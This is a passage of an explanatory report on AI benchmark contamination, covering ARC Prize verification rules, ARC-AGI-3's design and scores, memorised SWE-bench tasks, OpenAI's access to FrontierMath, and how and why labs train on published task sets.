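The released o3 scored only about 3% on new hidden tasks, so these seemed to be enough at first. But by 5 December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, at 37.6%.

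### What ARC Prize Verified requires

Companies had meanwhile begun to advertise ARC scores they had measured themselves, using different tasks and prompts. On 4 November 2025, ARC Prize responded with a certification programme, ARC Prize Verified. The foundation verifies a score only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks, and the developer may then display a badge. A panel of outside academics, including Melanie Mitchell, reviews the method. At the same time, the foundation announced donations from five AI laboratories and said these donations would not influence its testing.

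Neither that announcement nor the foundation's testing policy, as it stood on 23 November 2026, requires companies to disclose training on ARC data. Instead, the foundation requires providers to agree not to retain the hidden tasks, compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, and normally tests commercial models only if the company has gross revenue above $10 million a month. It reasons that companies with many customers are under pressure to build models that work on more than a benchmark.

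These rules deal with leaks and memorised public tasks. They are much less useful against a developer that trains on many similar puzzles, since this would raise the public and semi-private scores together. The revenue rule doesn't help much either, because a company can add ARC puzzles to a general model's training without making the model less useful to customers. OpenAI described its training of o3-preview this way.

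The foundation can investigate a developer for "targeting our evaluation sets", remove the developer's results and bar it from future tests. But the foundation does not define targeting in its policy, and it invites developers to use the training tasks.

Disclosure is therefore voluntary, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to say that it had mixed the public training and test sets and trained on a new split of the two. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with the foundation's semi-private results, which were still a valid test because Anthropic had not trained on those tasks. But the foundation's rules would not have revealed the error if Anthropic had said nothing.

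### Why hidden tasks stopped being enough

A model that has only memorised the public tasks will do badly on hidden ones. In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues described a different problem, which they called knowledge overfitting. A reasoning model can adapt what it has learned to somewhat different problems, so practising on similar tasks may be enough for it to solve hidden ones it has never seen.

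This requires that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, and that the model has trained on so many similar tasks that most hidden tasks have a close match in its training data. Suppose a hidden puzzle asks the solver to count the cells in a shape and draw a border whose colour depends on the count. A model already trained on both counting cells and choosing border colours would only need to combine the two. Few hidden puzzles would have such close matches among 300 training tasks, but many more would among several million.

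In *ARC-AGI-3*, published in revised form in April 2026, the foundation explained how a developer could obtain that many:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. A model tries to solve them and records its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning it produced, and the cycle starts again.

The model learns from whole chains of reasoning rather than from finished grids alone. The foundation thinks such a training loop could cover millions of tasks and greatly reduce, or even remove, the need to work out anything new during the test. Chollet had warned about training on this scale before o3 appeared, and the foundation now believes something similar has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

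The individual steps are now feasible. To create new puzzles for a private test set, Lenton and colleagues had six agents running Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, write 98 rules. Each rule came with one program to generate examples and another to solve them, so answers could be checked automatically. All 98 passed the mechanical checks, but the researchers dropped six because their solvers also solved existing public tasks. Opus 5.5 then solved 360 of 368 examples from the remaining 92. The researchers did not use the puzzles to train Opus, and their work does not show that a laboratory has run the full loop. The work also dates from late 2026, when models were better at writing puzzles than the models the foundation had in mind.

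It is less certain how far synthetic puzzles can raise a score. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the foundation's 2025 competition, used them heavily and combined them with test-time training. Its small model, with 4 billion weights, scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. This was the best result in the competition, but the model still failed about three quarters of the tasks despite a great deal of ARC practice. A larger reasoning model might gain more from the same puzzles.

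The diagnosis doesn't fit o3-preview well. If OpenAI really used only 300 tasks and no synthetic ones, the model's training data was far from a dense sample of possible ARC puzzles.

### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

The foundation's published evidence for the diagnosis comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. The prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours that people see in place of the digits, but the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does.

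This is good evidence that Gemini had processed ARC material and recognised the format, since nothing in a bare grid of numbers indicates that 6 is magenta. It is much weaker evidence of a training loop, because the colour code also appears in public software and discussions of the benchmark. A model could have learned it from web text in pretraining. Knowing the colour names also doesn't help much with finding a puzzle's rule.

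Chollet and colleagues asserted that knowledge overfitting was happening but could not determine whether it was accidental or intentional. They also thought that it helped models solve ARC tasks, but could not quantify by how much. Beger and colleagues came closer to measuring this by replacing the digits with symbols, but their test can't separate the effect of familiarity with ARC from other causes.

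OpenAI had told the foundation that it trained o3 on the public training set, and how much of the set it used. For Gemini 3, the foundation cited no statement by Google and had to infer exposure to ARC data from a fragment of the model's reasoning. It therefore knew even less about Gemini 3's training data than about o3's.

Some researchers now assume that leading models have trained on the public tasks. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how models solve ARC puzzles, advises caution with results on the ARC-AGI-1 training set because o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on it. The study introduces a new set of puzzles to estimate how models perform on puzzles they haven't seen.

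### How ARC-AGI-3 separates public and hidden tasks

The foundation concluded from its diagnosis that designers who want to test generalisation should draw hidden tasks from a different distribution than anything they publish, rather than use more examples from the same one. This reverses part of the thinking behind ARC-AGI-2, whose public and hidden evaluation sets the foundation had worked hard to make alike.

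ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can choose from a few actions. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each environment has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
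|---|---|---|
| Public tasks for training | 1,000 | None |
| Other public tasks | 120 for evaluation | 25 for demonstration |
| Hidden tasks | 240 | 110, half semi-private and half fully private |
| Hidden tasks compared with public ones | Closely matched to the public evaluation set | Deliberately different, with little overlap in game mechanics |

ARC-AGI-2 has almost five public tasks for every hidden one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden environments for every public one. The foundation also checked that environments differed from one another. It considered two environments too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each solution took 200 lines, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would be a warning that the environments were too similar.

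An early experiment supports the separation. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, software that wraps around a model and helps it play, for three public environments. It then tested them on public environments the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score in a variant of one environment rose from 0% to 97.1%, but in another environment it stayed at 0%. Preparing for particular games evidently did not help with every other game. However, the experiment tested harnesses rather than training, and a model trained on many games might transfer more of what it learned.

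The foundation also changed its attitude to preparation. In 2024 it defended practice on public tasks as the purpose of the training set. It now refuses to put scores from the public environments on its official leaderboard, and has released software that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human games. It also wants to discount systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, including those trained on many synthetic environments that resemble its own. But it has not explained how it would discount training that it can't observe and doesn't require anyone to disclose.

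Using different hidden tasks does not prevent such training. Lenton and colleagues had agents write 28 new games with the foundation's own game engine, and all 28 passed the team's automatic checks. A laboratory could do the same on a larger scale without seeing a hidden environment. Its games would cover the hidden mechanics only by luck or through variety, but they would at least teach a model to use the controls and explore.

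The separation also makes a large difference between public and hidden scores harder to explain. Such a difference is a sign of overfitting when both sets of tasks come from the same range, but its cause is less clear when the sets are meant to differ. For entries that outside developers submit for verification, the foundation allows a difference of 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 but 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation has also been inconsistent about which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder. The April 2026 paper describes the hidden set as harder, whereas the current policy describes the public demonstration set as harder than the semi-private set.

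### Scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how efficiently a model completes levels, not the share of games it solves. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10 / 20)² = 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and levels the model doesn't finish count as zero.

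| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Land's system | 2026 | 72.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 3 September 2026 | 99.9% |

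ARC Prize verified all of these scores. The 0.50% was the best result when ARC-AGI-3 came out, so models that did well on the older versions initially did poorly on the new format. The format stayed this difficult for only a few months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The company could therefore have trained for the skills and kinds of puzzle involved, though this doesn't show that it did.

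The two results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, come from different test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Both tests used the same model, so training data can't explain the 37-point difference. The main cause was probably how much of its earlier thinking the model could use, although the two best scores also came from different reasoning settings.

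With the Provider Adapter harness and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. High scores on the 25 public games would have meant much less. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which reports near-perfect play on those games, warns that the newer models may have been trained on them.

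Astra's results come from the semi-private environments, so familiarity with the public games alone is unlikely to explain them, though practice on many similar games could. Unlike the foundation's post about o3, its post about Astra has no note on the model's training data, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI used the public games, generated its own, or did neither.

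## What is known of labs training on other released task sets

The public record is just as incomplete for benchmarks other than ARC. Some developers have named the tasks they trained on, and Meta has said that it kept benchmark training sets out of one stage of training. Other cases became known because someone probed the finished models or objected to an undisclosed contract. These cases give some idea of how unusual OpenAI's training of o3-preview was, and of what developers do with freely available task sets.

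### Training sets that developers say they used

OpenAI had done much the same thing with GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it disclosed that GPT-4's training data included examples from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, the two mathematics benchmarks in Meta's later experiment. It held back part of those sets, so GPT-4 may or may not have trained on any given example. OpenAI wrote that the examples were a tiny fraction of the training, and advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between what a model would get on unfamiliar problems and what it would get after full tuning for the benchmark.

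GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. As with o1 and o3-preview, the gap reflects both a better model and any gain from training on the released problems. OpenAI checked a sample of the benchmark's problems and found about 1% of them in GPT-4's pretraining data, so memorised test problems can't explain much of the score.

Both in 2023 and with o3-preview, OpenAI added part of a benchmark's training set to a general mixture and described it as a tiny fraction of the whole. Using 75% of the ARC training set therefore looks more like OpenAI's routine than something devised for this benchmark. But in 2023 OpenAI explained in its own report how to interpret the score, whereas with o3 it left the written disclosure to the ARC Prize Foundation.

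Some developers were more specific in 2026. NVIDIA named task sets in its reports on several Nemotron models, including *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. *Arctic-SWE*, a study of how to train coding agents, accounts for every task in its main training runs.

| Report | Task sets named | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Coding tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and a subset of R2E | Fine-tuning on attempts by another model |
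| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reasoning Gym, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, among 37 datasets | Reinforcement learning |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 2,847 problems from past programming contests at Olympiad level | Reinforcement learning |
| *Arctic-SWE* | 7,500 coding tasks: 2,086 from R2E-Gym, 1,776 from SWE-rebench V2 and 3,638 from Scale-SWE | Reinforcement learning |

A typical coding task gives the model a real software project and a description of a bug, and a program runs tests to grade the repair. Researchers now publish such tasks specifically for training. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes this as a shift away from benchmarks meant only for evaluation, and cites SWE-Gym, with 2,438 tasks, and SWE-smith, with 50,000. *daVinci-Env* (2026) added another 45,300 tasks, called OpenSWE. Developers who train on these sets are using them as intended, as OpenAI did with ARC's public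 training set.

Before training, NVIDIA also set aside 372 of the contest problems for validation, about 12% of the total. OpenAI left out a larger share of the ARC set, a quarter.

NVIDIA's preparation for Vals.ai's Finance Agent benchmark is harder to classify, because NVIDIA used the benchmark's list of categories to guide its training but doesn't mention using any of the benchmark's own tasks in its account of the work. To improve the abilities the benchmark measures, NVIDIA built its own training environment, a simulated workplace with tools and a way of checking answers. A model generated analysts' questions from the public filings of large American companies. NVIDIA compared these questions with the list of categories and generated more where it found gaps.

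### Training sets that developers say they left out

By contrast, Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it kept the training sets of commonly used benchmarks out of the data for annealing, the last phase of pretraining. It did this to test how well Llama 3 could handle problems outside its training with only a few examples in the prompt. Meta did add the GSM8K and MATH training sets in a separate experiment.

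The policy covers only one stage of training, so Meta could follow it exactly and still have copies of the same problems in the web text it used earlier. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests that this is common. It tested four small open models for signs that they had memorised MATH, and gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a later Meta model, a contamination score of 51.2%. Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 70.8%, while Pythia-1.4B, the baseline, scored about 14.8%. For GSM8K, the signal disappeared on a slightly reworded version, which suggests that the models had memorised the original wording.

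This doesn't show that Meta broke its word, because Llama 3.2 came after the report and its developers may not have chosen the problems deliberately. But a promise about one stage of training is weak evidence of what a model has been exposed to overall.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's model on tasks from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Before training, the researchers removed every task from a software project used in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE, three coding benchmarks. This is stricter than removing the test tasks alone, because a model can learn a lot about a project from its other bugs. The remaining tasks still followed SWE-bench's format, so the model practised that kind of test without training on its contents. If OpenAI's account is right, the same was true of o3-preview's ARC training.

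### Test tasks in the training data of coding models

SWE-bench Verified was never meant for training. OpenAI published the 500 tasks in August 2024, after software engineers had checked them for errors, and the industry used them as a standard test of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because every leading model the company probed could reproduce some of the tasks or their solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

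OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original human-written fix, and 15 turns to elicit these details from the other model. Another model rated how much new information the responses contained. In the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

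Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and repair, including the correct line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced an exact repair from a short piece of the description.

These answers are convincing evidence that the models had trained on the material, but not that anyone chose to train on the benchmark. The tasks come from public software projects, so the original bug reports and fixes are available to any developer that trains on open-source code. Each task's identification number contains the project's name and the number of the proposed change on GitHub, so a model could have learned that too without seeing SWE-bench itself. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the proportion of the 500 tasks that each model memorized is unknown.

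The audit shows how such exposure can raise a score without making a model better at programming. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required adding an option with a particular name that the description never mentions. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had introduced this option in a later version, and a better programmer without that memory would probably have failed the test.

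Having test questions in the training data doesn't always affect a model's score much. OpenAI found a quarter of HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, in GPT-4's pretraining data, but GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole benchmark and 65.6% on the problems that weren't in the data. On the multiple-choice questions of an American law school admission test, GPT-4 did worse on those that had been in its training data (64%) than on the others (84%), though the questions it had trained on may have been harder. Finding test questions in the training data therefore isn't enough to work out how much they changed the score.

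OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same probe had found fewer and milder cases there. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI also presented o3 results in December 2024, raised the question of what a lab did with unpublished problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. It has access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produced the benchmark, may publish results for any model but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

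Few people knew this when OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%. That same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain the ownership or the access. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI described the arrangement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and objected that contributors should have been told their work might help improve AI models. The contractor knew of no agreement that stopped OpenAI from training on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that there was a verbal agreement (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

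In a statement copied by a forum user called bruce, someone at OpenAI wrote that the company had not trained on FrontierMath data, on anything derived from it, or on data aimed at the benchmark. The person added that OpenAI had downloaded the FrontierMath problems long after finalizing the training data. Epoch AI's project lead believed that OpenAI had reported its FrontierMath score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems, which it was still developing.

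Nat McAleese's assurance in December that FrontierMath was uncontaminated therefore depended on OpenAI's conduct. Nobody has produced evidence that the company broke the agreement. OpenAI admitted to training for ARC and denied training for FrontierMath, but o3-preview's ARC score was still the better protected of the two, because the ARC Prize Foundation ran the test itself and never had to give OpenAI the answers.

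### What labs pay for training tasks

Labs also buy tasks or make their own. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for an Epoch AI newsletter about reinforcement learning environments. Several interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though unusually complex software tasks can cost $20,000. A simulated copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter.

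The interviewees were anonymous and some of them sell these products, so the figures are rough, but they are consistent with other signs of strong demand. Labs also have staff who build environments, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A lab that spent $1 billion on tasks alone could buy between 500,000 and 5 million at the usual prices.

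At the same prices, the 300 ARC tasks would have cost $60,000 to $600,000, and the 45,300 OpenSWE tasks about $9 million to $91 million. The tasks that labs buy have probably been checked more, so these sums overstate what the free ones are worth. Even so, the potential savings give a developer reason to look at the free ones first.

Some of the tasks labs buy closely resemble existing benchmarks. Barber and Denain describe fixing a software bug, as in SWE-bench Verified, as a typical training task. The company Prime Intellect has offered to pay for environments based on well-known benchmarks. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmark environments. The same task can be used for training or as a benchmark, and only the buyer knows how it is used.

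### What the o3 disclosure adds

The o3 disclosure is unusually specific for a leading commercial model because it identifies the lab, the task set and the share of the set that the lab used. For GPT-4, OpenAI named the task sets but not the share it used. The models' answers in the SWE-bench audit show that they had been exposed to the tasks, but not whether a developer intended it. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath but has not admitted training on it.

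OpenAI's disclosure that it trained o3 on the public training set is a single case, and nobody outside the company has checked it. ARC's makers published those tasks for training, so OpenAI's use of them is weak evidence of how labs treat tasks that their makers ask them not to train on. Within four months, OpenAI also released a version of o3 that it said it had not trained directly on ARC.

### Whether labs will train on useful tasks once they are public

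One could infer from the episode that labs will train on any useful published set of tasks that a program can check. The best argument for this is that reinforcement learning requires many such tasks, and published ones are free, while labs otherwise pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for each. It would also take only one interested developer to make the prediction true.

ARC is a good test case because its puzzles have no obvious commercial use. OpenAI still included them in o3's training data. It may have hoped they would improve the model's general reasoning, or it may have wanted a good score on a famous benchmark. Other developers might have either motive. Anthropic later trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public ARC tasks, including some from the evaluation set.

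The four reports that name their training tasks are a selected sample, however, and can't show what proportion of all published sets ends up in training. Developers sometimes name the sets they used, but they don't list the ones they ignored. Some also appear to have passed up sets they could have used. Meta left benchmark training sets out of its annealing data. OpenAI had hundreds of checkable FrontierMath problems with solutions and, if its denial is true, didn't train on them. Developers evidently sometimes forgo free tasks because of a contract or because they want meaningful scores.

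"Useful" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether labs trained on the set. Otherwise, one could dismiss any neglected set as useless. For reinforcement learning, a reasonable definition of a useful task is one that the model solves sometimes but not always, and where it can't get a wrong answer past the program that checks it. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, which works only if some attempts succeed and others fail.

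Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Training methods that compare a model's attempts at the same task learn nothing from the task if every attempt gets the same score. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 99% for p = 0.5, but 15% for p = 0.02 and 8% for p = 0.99. *Arctic-SWE* accordingly drops a task for good once the model solves it in all eight attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches around 70%.

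A published task set may be useful for training only a few generations of models. GPT-4o would probably have failed most attempts at ARC puzzles, except the easiest ones, while Claude Opus 5 would have little to learn from the puzzles. o3-preview came between these two models, when the public tasks were probably most useful for reinforcement learning.

Labs also have good reason to reject faulty tasks, because training on a task requires expensive computation even if the task itself is free. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the company Mechanize of about $2,400 in computation per task, or $720,000 for 300 tasks. *Arctic-SWE* reports that its tasks went through two rounds of screening and that 1,233 descriptions had to be rewritten to state what the tests check.

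It is therefore reasonable to expect at least one lab to train on a well-made task set whose difficulty suits current models, especially if its makers permit this. The o3 disclosure supports this prediction by providing an example. OpenAI's own choice for the released o3 contradicts the stronger claim that every lab will use every such set.

### Whether publishing tasks gives a lab a new ability

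Publishing a task set gives a lab an ability it would otherwise lack only if training on the tasks improves what the model can do, not just its score on one benchmark. The lab must also have been unable to get the same improvement from other material.

The o3 episode provides little evidence of either. ARC's public tasks had been available since 2019, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, so publication alone hadn't enabled OpenAI's models to solve them. The released o3 solved about half of the semi-private tasks without direct training on ARC. Even if the 300 tasks account for the whole gap between the two versions of o3, OpenAI could have replaced them. Chollet had made the entire benchmark by himself, so a lab could have paid puzzle designers to make 300 more tasks for a tiny fraction of its computing budget. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's computing budget for research and development at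 around $19 billion in 2026.

A published set is most likely to make a difference for a developer with little money. The main runs in *Arctic-SWE* used 7,500 published tasks and nothing else. Buying that many would cost $1.5 million to $15 million, more than most university groups can afford. *SWE-TRACE* calls the availability of environments a bottleneck in research on coding agents, and the interviewees said that checking quality was harder than finding experts to write tasks. A good published set provides environments that have already been checked, for free.

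Publication could also help rich labs in fields where nobody has yet built a reliable way to check answers. Chollet and colleagues argue that gathering knowledge of a field and building such checks is expensive, specialised work, and that how much AI can automate now depends on society's willingness to pay for it. If they are right, publishing the first good checking program for a neglected field may supply what the labs were missing. A lab might have built one eventually, but with the published program it could gain the ability years sooner.

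The main objection is that labs can usually find substitutes for a released task set. In coding, a developer that lost access to SWE-Gym could use SWE-smith, R2E-Gym or OpenSWE, so the first published set in a field probably matters far more than the tenth. In finance, NVIDIA generated questions from public company filings. Publication mostly saves large labs money and time in fields like these.

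This objection is weaker in fields where experts are scarce and nobody sells similar tasks. Publishing tasks there might well give even a large lab a new ability. ARC is a poor example, because its puzzles are easy to check and require no specialist knowledge. To measure what publication contributed, a researcher would have to compare a model trained on the published tasks with one trained on the best substitute the lab could have bought or made. A comparison with an untrained model would overstate the contribution, because a lab without the published tasks would probably have trained on something else.
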